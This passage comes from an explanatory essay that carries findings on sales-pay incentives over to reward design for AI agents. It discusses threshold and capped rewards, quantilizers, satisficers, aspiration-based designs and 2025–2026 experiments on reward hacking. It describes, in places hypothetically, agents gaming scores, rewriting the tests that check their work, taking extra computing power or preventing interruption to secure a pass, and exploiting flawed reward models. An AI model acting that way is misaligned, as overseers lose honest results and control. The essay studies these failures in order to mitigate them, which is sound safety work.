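The higher rate applied to every point, so pay jumped between 21 and 22 points, as it did for the Swedish salespeople when they reached a new level. The accelerating plan was better only for someone who would beat their earlier best by at least 1.5 points.

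Participants also predicted their score before each round and earned up to 50 cents extra for accuracy. Most were not overconfident. In the last six rounds, 38% of predictions were too high and 56% were too low. But some participants kept overestimating themselves, and 20% to 30% of choices in each round were mistakes, meaning the other plan would have paid more.

Highly overconfident participants were 45 percentage points more likely to choose the accelerating plan by mistake, which cost them about 16% of their pay. Both estimates are probably too high because the researchers measured overconfidence as the predicted score minus the actual score. Someone who had an unusually bad round would look overconfident and would also be more likely to have picked the wrong plan. When the researchers replaced the actual score with one based on the participant's trend over the nine rounds, the link was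 still strong, but the difference fell to 26 percentage points and the loss to 9%.

Participants saw their score and pay after every round, but overconfidence led to about as many mistakes in the last three rounds as it had earlier. Some participants also got a report after the sixth round showing how much money they had lost by choosing the wrong plan, but the report made no detectable difference.

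Participants who chose the linear plan scored 8% lower than those randomly assigned to it. Larkin and Leider infer that linear pay attracts some unmotivated people who doubt themselves, so a firm might keep them away by offering only an accelerating plan. Participants who chose the accelerating plan did no better than those randomly assigned to it, so the firm would benefit from avoiding weak workers, not from attracting especially good ones.

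A firm could also save money if its sellers overestimate what they will earn. In a survey that Larkin and Leider cite, salespeople at one software company expected annual commissions almost eight times as large as the actual average. Nobody paid them to answer accurately, so the true gap may have been smaller. In the experiment, the accelerating plan paid more on average than the linear one, partly because participants improved with practice. A firm using these rates would have lost more on the people who chose well than it saved on those who chose badly.

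The same bias can make a threshold bonus attractive. In the earlier two-effort example, a $2,000 bonus for three sales cost the firm $800 on average because a hard-working seller earned it 40% of the time. A seller who thinks her chance is 60% values it at $1,200. Larkin and Leider cite a laboratory study by Sautmann (2009) in which employers could pay overconfident people less by offering one wage for high output and another for low. The saving depends on sellers overestimating how much hard work helps, or at least believing that it helps. A seller who thinks she will probably reach the quota without working hard may take the job and put in little effort.

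## What carries over from paid workers to trained agents

Much of the theory of pay is about how much a firm must pay people to do work they would rather not do. Developers don't have to pay the AI agents they train, so only some of what happened with sellers, dealers and recruiters should also happen with agents.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Researchers call each complete attempt at a task an episode. A scoring rule turns the result into a reward, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for getting a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Developers of language models use the same method, for example to improve a model's maths and coding after it has learned from vast amounts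 of internet text.

### How reward differs from pay

A seller dislikes effort, and her commission compensates her for it. She knows how the plan works, and if the company changes it, she can change her behaviour the next day. In training, reward changes the agent itself, so an agent that picked up a habit may keep it later, when nobody is scoring the work. The agent also doesn't need to know the scoring rule. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a training process can exploit a scorer's mistakes without anything in it representing those mistakes, because it only has to favour whatever scores well.

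Reward also costs the developer nothing, and an agent can't turn down the job. Some arguments for bonuses depend on a minimum wage or on which workers a pay plan attracts, so they don't apply to training. The multitasking problem still applies, because it depends on what the developer measures rather than on what the agent costs.

Extra effort doesn't reduce an agent's reward unless developers penalise time, steps or tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Suppose an agent passes 98% of the time if it checks its work thoroughly, which takes 20,000 tokens, and 95% of the time if it checks briefly, which takes 5,000. If a pass earns 1 and there is no token penalty, thorough checking earns more on average (0.98 against 0.95). With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, thorough checking earns 0.78 and brief checking earns 0.90. Training would then favour the agent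 that does less, much as a quota favours a seller who eases off once she has met it.

### When every attempt passes

Without such a penalty, a trained agent has no reason to stop working when it reaches a target. What can stop is its improvement.

A common way to train language models is to compare several attempts at the same task. The training process subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Behaviour in attempts with a positive result becomes more likely, and behaviour in attempts with a negative result becomes less likely. With eight attempts and a threshold reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the signals are:

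| Result | Signal for each pass | Signal for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 passes | 0 | |
| 7 passes, 1 failure | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 passes, 4 failures | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 pass, 7 failures | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 failures | | 0 |

With seven passes, for example, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so each pass gets (1 − 0.875) ÷ 0.331, or about 0.38.

A group of eight attempts that all pass gives the agent nothing to learn from, even if some attempts were excellent and others barely passed. Learning therefore fades as the agent improves rather than stopping at a particular point. An agent that passes 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts in about 66% of groups, and one that passes 99% of the time will do so in about 92%.

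The agent also learns nothing from eight failures, but it keeps trying, and a single lucky pass produces a strong signal. This differs from the sellers who were too far behind, who gave up because they could see that more work wouldn't earn them the bonus.

A graded score still distinguishes between passing attempts. Suppose the reward is a score out of 100 and the pass mark is 80. If seven attempts score 80 and one scores 96, all eight pass, but the training signal is −0.38 for each of the seven and +2.65 for the best one. Training therefore pushes the agent toward whatever it did differently in that attempt.

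The signals would be the same if the best attempt had scored 81, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A graded score can therefore push an agent hard toward an improvement too small to matter, or toward an attempt the scorer overrated. Under a threshold reward, scoring errors matter only when they move an attempt across the pass mark.

### Which findings should carry over

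Quality should level off above a threshold, provided that the agent can pass reliably and nothing else in the reward depends on quality. How far above depends on how much the agent's scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 82 is enough to pass a mark of 80 about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the agent needs an average of 90 to pass as often. A threshold reward may therefore produce better work on tasks with less predictable results. If developers also penalise tokens or time, quality should fall back toward the threshold once the agent finds ways to pass that use less of either.

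**Gaming should concentrate near the threshold**, as it did among car dealers and sales managers, if the agent can roughly estimate its honest score and can inflate it only slightly. Suppose it can add 5 points. Under linear reward, it gains those 5 points on every attempt. With a pass mark of 80, inflating the score helps only when the honest score would be at least 75 but below 80, though the agent then gains the full reward for passing.

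The condition often doesn't hold for agents. A dealer who sold cars below cost to reach a target lost money on each sale, so he had a reason to do it only when the bonus was close. An agent may be able to inflate every score without a similar loss, in which case it has no reason to wait until it is close to a target. If it can rewrite the tests that check its work, it can turn even a hopeless attempt into a pass.

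**Agents can be expected to shift work between scored periods only if something carries over from one period to the next.** In much of reinforcement learning, every episode starts afresh, so the agent has no work to bring forward or delay. It could have a reason to shift work if it kept files, money or customers between episodes and training also credited its actions for the rewards they bring later. A year-long simulation of a shop with monthly sales targets would create the same incentive within a single episode, because an agent that had already met its March target could gain by leaving an order until April.

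Ratcheting depends on the same link. Developers may raise the pass mark as an agent improves, just as the contact lens company raised its sellers' quotas. The sellers could expect this and hold back. But if training treats each episode separately, an agent gets no credit for keeping later targets low, so it shouldn't learn from reward alone to hold back.

**An uncapped score rewards an agent for using more resources and neglecting unmeasured work** as long as either raises the score. For example, an agent rewarded for making a program run faster may use ever more computing power for small gains, or remove safety checks that slow the program down. A threshold reward stops favouring these changes once the program reliably meets the target speed, though it may have favoured some of them before then.

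An agent that reaches the threshold won't necessarily turn to the neglected work. The drug company's sellers made more visits to doctors after meeting their quota because the company had asked for those visits. Past the threshold, an agent gets no further reward for either kind of work, so its behavior depends on habits from earlier training.

Selecting for a score can cause neglect of what it doesn't measure, even without changing the agent. Wahi describes a production system in which revising only the prompt raised the share of explanations that matched an AI judge's standard from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at finding defects.

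### Why a capped agent may still want more resources

Producing more than the cap earns an agent nothing, but this removes its reason to acquire resources only if it is already certain to reach the cap.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing and has a 0.90 chance of doing so. If taking extra computing power raises the chance to 0.97, its expected reward rises by 0.07. Taking still more, enough to raise the chance to 0.99, adds another 0.02. The cap removes the reward for scoring above the threshold, but the agent still gains from making a pass more likely. The same argument applies to anything else that protects a pass, such as keeping a spare copy of the work or preventing someone from interrupting it.

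A cap can even create a reason to take resources that the agent would not otherwise have. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 100, but with extra computing power it would always score 80:

| Reward | Average without extra power | Average with extra power |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the score | 80 | 80 |
| Linear up to 80, then flat | 70 | 80 |

The extra power adds nothing under linear reward, because good and bad luck average out. With the cap, a score of 100 earns no more than a score of 80, so the agent gains by making its results steadier.

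The incentive does shrink as the chance of passing approaches 1. An agent that passes 99.9% of the time can gain at most 0.001 per episode, so a small penalty for using computing power would be enough to discourage it from taking more. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.05 per helping, the first helping would be worth taking but the second would not. With an uncapped score, a small penalty may not be enough, because the gain from more resources may never become small. A cap is therefore most useful on tasks that the agent already does reliably, combined with a penalty for anything it might take to raise its chance of passing.

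### Agents that settle for enough

Researchers have long looked for an alternative to maximisers, agents that look for the best option. The simplest candidate is a satisficer, which stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer could be as dangerous as a maximiser. His satisficer aims for a set level of expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and the level is 9, it meets its goal once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility. If finding a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer can therefore reach its level by turning itself into a maximiser.

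A reader's comment on the post gives an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximiser. In a game show, a coin toss decides whether the contestant gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a round where it can accept 9 or turn them down for 10. A satisficer with a level of 9 would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so it would average 8.5, which is below its level. A maximiser would turn down the 9 for the 10 and average 9, so the satisficer has a reason to become one before the coin toss.

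The example works only if the satisficer cannot commit to a plan. If it could decide before the toss to turn down the 9, it would reach its level without rewriting itself. Armstrong accepts that a satisficer choosing whole strategies would avoid the rewriting, but adds that in many situations it would behave as a maximiser anyway.

Other commenters objected that the problem disappears if the limit is part of what the agent values. If anything above 9 paperclips is worth exactly 9, waiting for the 10 gains nothing, and the average is 8.5 either way. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a limit on its utility. Both sides agreed that the remaining dispute was about words.

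Under Armstrong's definition, a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips counts as good enough, because its average value is 10. If the limit applies to each outcome before averaging, the same gamble is worth almost nothing. Training on a capped reward works this way, because it caps each episode's score. An agent that learned to pursue this reward would have no use for such a gamble and no reason to become an uncapped maximiser. But it would still have the reason to insure itself, and Armstrong notes that an agent with bounded utility might obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

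Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a different reason to doubt that settling for less is safe. They argue that many decision rules, not just maximising, tend to lead to power-seeking if changing the goal can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. Suppose an agent could bring about any of ten outcomes, but nine of them require it to take control of more resources first. If the designers' goal makes two outcomes acceptable, and every pair is equally likely to be chosen, then an agent that picks between the two at random will take control nine times out of ten, and so will an agent that picks the better one.

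The argument is based on a count of possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. It is a reason not to assume that a modest goal is safe, but it can't be used to predict what an agent with a particular goal will do.

### Quantilizers

A satisficer also has no rule for choosing among options that are all good enough, so it may choose a harmful one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule in a paper that MIRI summarises in *New paper* (2015). Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people would do in its place. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, such as the top 10%.

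Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Suppose that one engineer in 1,000 would take a colleague's computers without permission to finish a task, and that each such case costs $100,000:

| Agent | Chance of taking the computers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the engineers | 1 in 1,000 | $100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | At most 1 in 100 | At most $1,000 |
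| Maximiser, if taking them works best | Certain | $100,000 |

This limits insurance even if the designers don't foresee every form it might take. Taylor also addresses the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work. People rarely do this, so if the original distribution gives it a low probability, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

The protection weakens as the agent becomes more selective. Picking from the top 0.1% would make an action up to 1,000 times as likely, and in the example the limit would then allow the agent to take the computers every time. The method also depends heavily on the original distribution, because a quantilizer that starts from the behavior of reckless people may be ten times as reckless as they are.

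Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also have difficulty with long tasks. If the agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each step, a harmful plan that needs three particular steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Picking from the top 10% of complete plans instead may not improve its work much. If a plan has 100 steps and an ordinary person gets each one right half the time, the top 10% of plans average only about 59 correct steps, compared with 50 for all plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation, but the method requires assumptions about how harm arises over time.

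#### When the guarantee holds

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the limit on losses also requires a ceiling on how much good an action can do that the score misses. Without that ceiling, people's actions could look acceptable on average only because a few do enormous good that the score ignores. A quantilizer might discard those few and keep the harmful actions they had offset. If unmeasured harm is limited instead, either copying people or maximising the score offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

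Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximise the score leaned and fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being further to the right. The third was a pinball game where the player could trap the ball to collect points. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human attempts.

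In all three tasks, the maximiser gamed the score, and the quantilizers did better than it at the real aim. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of attempts also did much better than plain imitation of people on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization beat the alternatives on these tasks is therefore overstated. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

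#### A cap combined with a penalty for change

A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out a related safeguard in language-model training, where developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The commenter thinks Taylor's more important contribution was to show that quantilizing is the best choice when designers know a safe way to behave but know nothing about the possible costs except that they are never negative.

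Capping the reward makes this penalty more like a quantilizer. The penalty is usually a weight times the average logarithm of how much more likely the agent's behaviour has become. If reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises reward minus the penalty makes no attempt more than e^(1/weight) times as likely as before. That limit is about 7 times for a weight of 0.5, but about 22,000 times for a weight of 0.1, which would offer little protection. An uncapped reward removes the limit, because a high enough score can outweigh any fixed penalty.

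The penalty isn't a full substitute for a quantilizer. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem, though Carey's agents show it can be done approximately on small tasks with plenty of human examples. The reply's writer prefers AIs that value each additional gain less than the last. Such an AI should be more willing to accept a safe, modest outcome than to gamble on a huge one. But just as people who dislike risk buy more insurance, it would still have an incentive to take resources that make success more certain.

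### Aiming for a chance of success below 1

Insurance is valuable to a capped agent because a higher chance of passing is always better. Designers can change that by making a particular chance of success the goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can take such goals. Its designers give it an aspiration, a range of acceptable average results, instead of a quantity to maximise. For example, they can ask for at least a 90% chance of a desired event and at most a 1% chance of an undesired one. An agent with a 90% chance of passing has then already met its goal and gains nothing by raising it to 97%.

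At each step, the agent works out which average results are still possible after each action and adjusts its aspiration to fit. Suppose it aims to score 80 on average. A cautious action allows an average from 40 to 70, and a bold one allows 90 to 100. The agent can take each half the time, aiming for 70 after the cautious action and for 90, rather than 100, after the bold one.

An agent can average 80 by scoring 100 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, so Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the spread of results small. Since many plans can meet the same aspiration, the agent can also choose safer ones. It might avoid positions from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings, or stay close to how people normally do the task. They advise against maximising these safety measures, because that could bring back the problems of maximising.

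This is a more direct answer to the insurance argument than a cap, but it requires much more of the designers. The agent needs a good model of what its actions will cause. If it wrongly predicts a 90% chance of success, it will settle for less than the designers wanted. The method in the paper also assumes that the set of situations is finite and that the agent never returns to one it has left.

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), an account of the wider project, adopts the stricter working assumption that designers should write the decision rule themselves rather than let it emerge from training. This rules out an agent that consists of one large trained network. Dima and colleagues think reinforcement learning could supply some of the estimates the method needs, and they report encouraging early experiments with a single measure. But the decision rule would still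 be separate from what the agent learned, so a developer can't get the same protection just by capping a language model's reward.

An agent might also get around a fixed decision rule by having another system maximise on its behalf. The project's introduction says a ban on maximising would have to cover this too, but leaves the problem for later work.

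## Training experiments with capped and threshold rewards

The predictions about trained agents have so far rested mostly on arithmetic. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 report experiments that bear on them, though most of the researchers wanted better training methods and had no interest in pay. Their reward rules are variations on two formulas:

capped reward = the smaller of the score and the cap

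threshold reward = 1 if the score reaches the pass mark, and 0 otherwise

If the cap and the pass mark are both 80, scores of 80 and 95 get the same reward under either rule. A score of 79 gets more than a score of 60 under the capped reward, but the same under the threshold reward.

### Boxes that are good enough

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the area the box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the boxes are the same size, a box shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, one shifted by a seventh scores 0.75, and one shifted by about a nineteenth scores 0.9.

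They compared networks trained on a pass mark with one trained on the score itself. The table shows how often each network did much better than either pass mark required:

| Reward | Images with a score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 2% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 24% |
| The score itself | About 39% |

This fits the prediction that quality levels off above a threshold. A box that scores 0.6 already earns full reward under the lower threshold, so a tighter box earns no more. Raising the threshold to 0.75 closed about 60% of the gap.

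The comparison changes the training method as well as the reward, because the researchers used the score itself with their own method, TailRL, which extends an earlier method for pass-or-fail rewards. A network's average score equals its chance of beating a pass mark, averaged over every possible mark from 0 to 1, so a continuous score is in effect a small threshold bonus at every level. Ordinary training raises that average. TailRL raises the average logarithm of the same chances, so going from 1% to 2% at a hard mark counts as much as going from 50% to 100% at an easy one.

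TailRL therefore favors rare, excellent boxes more strongly than ordinary training does. On the same continuous score, it did better with 16 attempts per image than two standard methods did with 1,024. Some of the 39% probably comes from TailRL itself, and a standard method trained on the continuous score might have shown a smaller advantage over the pass marks.

### Levelling off without a threshold

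A reward that keeps rising doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps improving. In another of their experiments, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow programs to run faster. A rewrite that failed any test scored 0. A correct rewrite's score was its speed relative to the original, so an exact copy scored 1 and a program three times as fast scored 3.

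Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Two standard training methods soon taught the model to copy the original program. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, but the average reward settled just below 1. Even the best of 1,024 attempts at a new program was no faster than the original.

With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast on average. The model also wrote more incorrect programs than the copying models. It was still improving when training stopped, so these results are not final.

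A hypothetical group of 16 attempts shows the difference between TailRL and the standard methods, which include the group comparison described earlier. TailRL splits the credit for each score level equally among the attempts that got past it, then subtracts the average credit.

| Attempts | Score | Signal, group comparison | Signal, TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong programs | 0 | −0.48 | −0.19 |
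| 3 copies | 1 | +0.80 | +0.06 |
| 1 faster program | 3 | +3.36 | +2.06 |

Four attempts share the credit for the first unit of speed, so each gets 0.25. The faster program gets all the credit for the other two units. Under TailRL, its signal is 33 times that of a copy, compared with about four times under the standard method.

Faster programs were also rare. If 2.1% of attempts are faster, at most about 29% of groups of 16 contain one. In the other groups, no attempt beats a copy, so training reinforces copying. As copies take over, faster programs become rarer still. An agent's quality may therefore level off because of a cap, or because training reinforced a safe habit before the agent found anything better.

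### When the pass mark is out of reach

A threshold reward teaches the agent nothing when every attempt in a group fails, because none scores above the group's average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, studied this problem in programming, where a solution must usually pass a whole set of tests. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same reward as one that doesn't run.

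Rewarding the share of tests passed, which is linear pay with the test as the unit, greatly reduced the number of groups with no signal. But Qwen3-8B solved fewer competition problems after training this way than after training on pass or fail.

They blame the large number of easy tests. On 53% of the problems in one training collection, the untrained model already passed more than nine-tenths of the tests at least 80% of the time. A program can therefore beat the group's average by being reliable on easy tests, without improving on hard ones. The researchers call this cardinality bias, because the number of easy tests matters more than what they show.

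Suppose a problem has nine easy tests, each of which 90% of the group's programs pass, and one hard test that 10% pass. No program passes all ten. Program A passes every easy test, while program B passes the hard test but fails two easy ones because of a small mistake.

| | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed | Reweighted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Program B | 0 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
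| Group average | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed reinforces program A and discourages program B, even though B has solved the hard part. In the last column, each test's weight is divided by the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so the nine easy tests together count as much as the hard one. This weighting gives B a strong positive signal and A none.

The researchers' full formula also gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass:

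weight of a test = e^(−*a* × pass rate) ÷ number of tests with a similar pass rate

Here *a* sets how much more the rarely passed tests count. The researchers keep a separate reward for passing the whole set, so their rule adds a bonus to a per-unit reward, as the office-equipment company's plan did. The rule's largest gain over other methods was 8.83 percentage points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

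The Navy's recruiting quota, which counted every contract equally, created a similar problem. Programming adds another difficulty, because a program that passes nine tests out of ten may be worthless, whereas each windshield a Safelite installer fitted was useful on its own. Linear reward is therefore a poor guide for work that has no value until it is complete.

Partial credit may also do little if complete success is extremely rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to solve mazes written as text. Only a shortest route to the goal scored 1, but failed attempts earned more partial credit the closer they ended to the goal. At the start, the models found a shortest route between 0.01% and about 1% of the time, depending on how many example paths they had first learned to imitate. With 16 attempts per maze, the chance of finding at least one shortest route was therefore between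 0.16% and 15%.

From the weakest starting points, TailRL learned reliably but the standard methods didn't, even though the models could earn partial credit on every attempt. A linear reward can thus leave an agent stuck far from its target, as a threshold reward can, but for a different reason. The linear reward still provides a signal, but it mostly favors attempts slightly better than the rest.

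### Putting a ceiling on a flawed score

In the experiments described so far, the score was a good measure of what the researchers wanted. Chatbot developers often lack such a measure, so they train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

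*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether capping the reward helps. The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred response only about 70% of the time, which left many mistakes for Gemma to exploit. Another language model judged whether Gemma's responses were better than those it gave before this stage of training.

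Without a ceiling, the reward kept rising while the chatbot won fewer and fewer of these comparisons. The researchers then tried plain caps, including one at 5:

reward = the smaller of the score and 5

Lower caps reduced the reward model's scores but improved the responses, according to the judge. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour had a similar effect. Both results suggest that very high scores came largely from the reward model's mistakes.

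The researchers preferred a cap that takes hold gradually:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

The reference score is the score the reward model gives to a response from the original chatbot. A response with the same score gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring 5 points higher raises the reward to 0.993, and the next 5 points add less than 0.01. Training therefore gives the chatbot a strong incentive to make early improvements but almost no incentive to reach extreme scores.

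After one pass through the training data, the win rates against the original chatbot, adjusted for the length of responses, were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Uncapped score | 0.1% |
| Score kept within a band around its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Gradual cap | 70.8% |

The uncapped chatbot's responses had become more than twice as long as the original's, and those in the second row more than three times as long. The chatbot in that row also had a cap, but the cap was tied to the average score, so it rose as the chatbot learned to score higher. This probably explains why the cap gave so little protection.

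These experiments support capping a flawed score, but part of the benefit comes from a problem that pay doesn't have. The training method, PPO, relies on a second network that predicts future reward. Very large rewards make those predictions unstable, which makes the updates to the chatbot erratic. Fu and colleagues think this is an important reason the cap helped. As they would expect, the benefit was smaller with a method that doesn't use such a network. One of the four models they tried, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even without a cap.

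The cap also did little to improve the best version of the chatbot that appeared during training. Its main advantage was that the chatbot stayed good for longer, so the exact point at which developers stopped training mattered less. This is useful because developers can't tell from the reward alone when a chatbot trained without a cap has started to get worse.

The penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour can't explain the difference. These experiments used a penalty weight of 0.005, so the limit given earlier allows any response to become up to e^200 times more likely, which rules out almost nothing.

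### When a cap treats good and excellent alike

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at what a plain cap loses in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They used a reward to steer a language model's choice of words as it wrote, without training the model. The results are therefore evidence about the reward formulas, but not about the habits an agent would learn from them.

In their theory, the steered model may not move too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty weight of 1, the best it can do is multiply each response's original probability by e^reward and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three possible answers to a question are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the user:

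| Reward | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Equal to the answer's value | 28% | 38% | 34% | 2.06 |
| Value capped at 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 1.81 |
| 2 for the best answer, 0 for the others | 37% | 18% | 45% | 2.09 |

The cap makes the model much less likely to give the best answer, because that answer earns no more than an acceptable one. The threshold reward never exceeds 2 either, but it gives the whole reward to the best answer.

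The researchers prove that a threshold is always best if the reward has to stay between 0 and some limit *B*:

reward = *B* if the answer's value is above the mark, and 0 if it is below

The right mark equals the average value the steered model ends up producing. In the example this is about 2.09, so only the answer worth 3 passes. This resembles the case for bonuses under limited liability, where concentrating all the incentive pay on the strongest results can be best.

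In practice the researchers replace the jump with a steep slope, using a formula like the gradual cap above but centred on the mark. They estimate a separate mark for each question from ten sample responses. The table gives average scores on one set of questions for two ways of steering Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Uncapped score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
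| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Gradual threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The paper concludes that a plain cap reduces reward hacking but erases differences among good answers. The second column fits this conclusion, since the cap removed nearly all the improvement from steering, but in the first column the cap did no harm.

The scores also come from the same reward model that guided the steering, so a high score could itself result from reward hacking. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 compare responses. It rated those from the gradual threshold at least as good as those from the uncapped score in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the gradual threshold's responses were better.

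A threshold worked well here but badly in the box-drawing experiment, and where it was set probably explains much of the difference. A fixed threshold of 0.5 does not change once the network can easily exceed it, a problem firms also have with quotas. The threshold in this method depends on what the model can do with each question, so some responses should always fall above it and some below.

### A bounded reward that didn't protect the task

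*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting the total reward from a source is enough to make that source safe. An agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, and slower solutions earned less.

Metoyer added a second reward, modelled on hunger. The agent had three "needs", for seeing something new, picking up an object and opening a door. Each need started at 0.5, grew over time and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The formulas were:

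drive = the sum of the squares of the three needs

reward for a step = drive before the step − drive after it

Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and can't go below zero, so the agent can't collect more than 0.75 from this source.

Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero, like a button that makes hunger disappear. Across four settings, agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid task, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

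The bound made ignoring the task a bad strategy, as intended. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task. An agent that had found the best strategy would therefore have solved the task.

Nearly all of these agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned to do so again, and their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests an explanation, which the experiments did not test. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low enough to collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. Without the button, an agent has to pick up the key and open the door to relieve two of its needs, and those steps also lead to the goal. The frequent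 small rewards from the button may also have made it harder for the agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

The agents failed to learn the task, but they weren't compulsively pressing the button. In two of the four settings, they pressed it less often than they would have by choosing at random. Limiting what an agent can gain from gaming the reward doesn't ensure that it learns the task.

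Charging the agent for each press did help. In one of the settings, the results were:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No button | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, 91 presses would lose the agent 9.1, far more than it could ever gain from the needs. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at this penalty. The result fits the earlier argument that a modest penalty can outweigh a bounded gain, but the penalty must be large enough to affect an agent that is still behaving almost at random. With no second reward, 11 of 20 runs solved the task, so adding the reward without a penalty for pressing the button was worse than adding nothing.

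The bound did prevent another kind of gaming in some settings. When agents received a fixed bonus each time they picked something up, with no limit on how often, all 20 runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, about 297 times an episode. Under the same training settings, no agent did this with the bounded reward. Some did after a common adjustment that rescales the training signals, including in 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew quickly, even though doing so lowered the agent's total reward. A bonus given only once for each kind of event avoided the problem, and all 20 runs solved the task.

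These results come from two simple grid tasks and one learning method. Metoyer also didn't vary the setting that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, which could matter a lot because the agents' main failing is that their choices stay random.

### Whether agents acquire resources

None of the five papers measured whether a cap makes an agent less likely to acquire resources. The agents had a fixed number of steps or attempts and could not get more computing power, money or time to improve their chance of passing. Two predictions therefore remain untested: that a capped agent will still take resources as insurance, and that a small penalty will stop it from doing so once it passes reliably.

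A direct test would let agents buy extra computing power at a small price, and train some on a linear reward, some on a capped reward and some on a pass mark. If the earlier arithmetic is right, agents trained on a pass mark should buy extra power while it noticeably raises their chance of passing and stop as that chance approaches 1. Researchers would have to vary the difficulty of the task, because agents that always pass or never pass would have little reason to buy.

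The papers also didn't test whether gaming concentrates just below a pass mark, or whether agents move work between scored periods. Agents could not have moved work in these experiments because they started each attempt afresh.

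## Language-model agents told to hit a target

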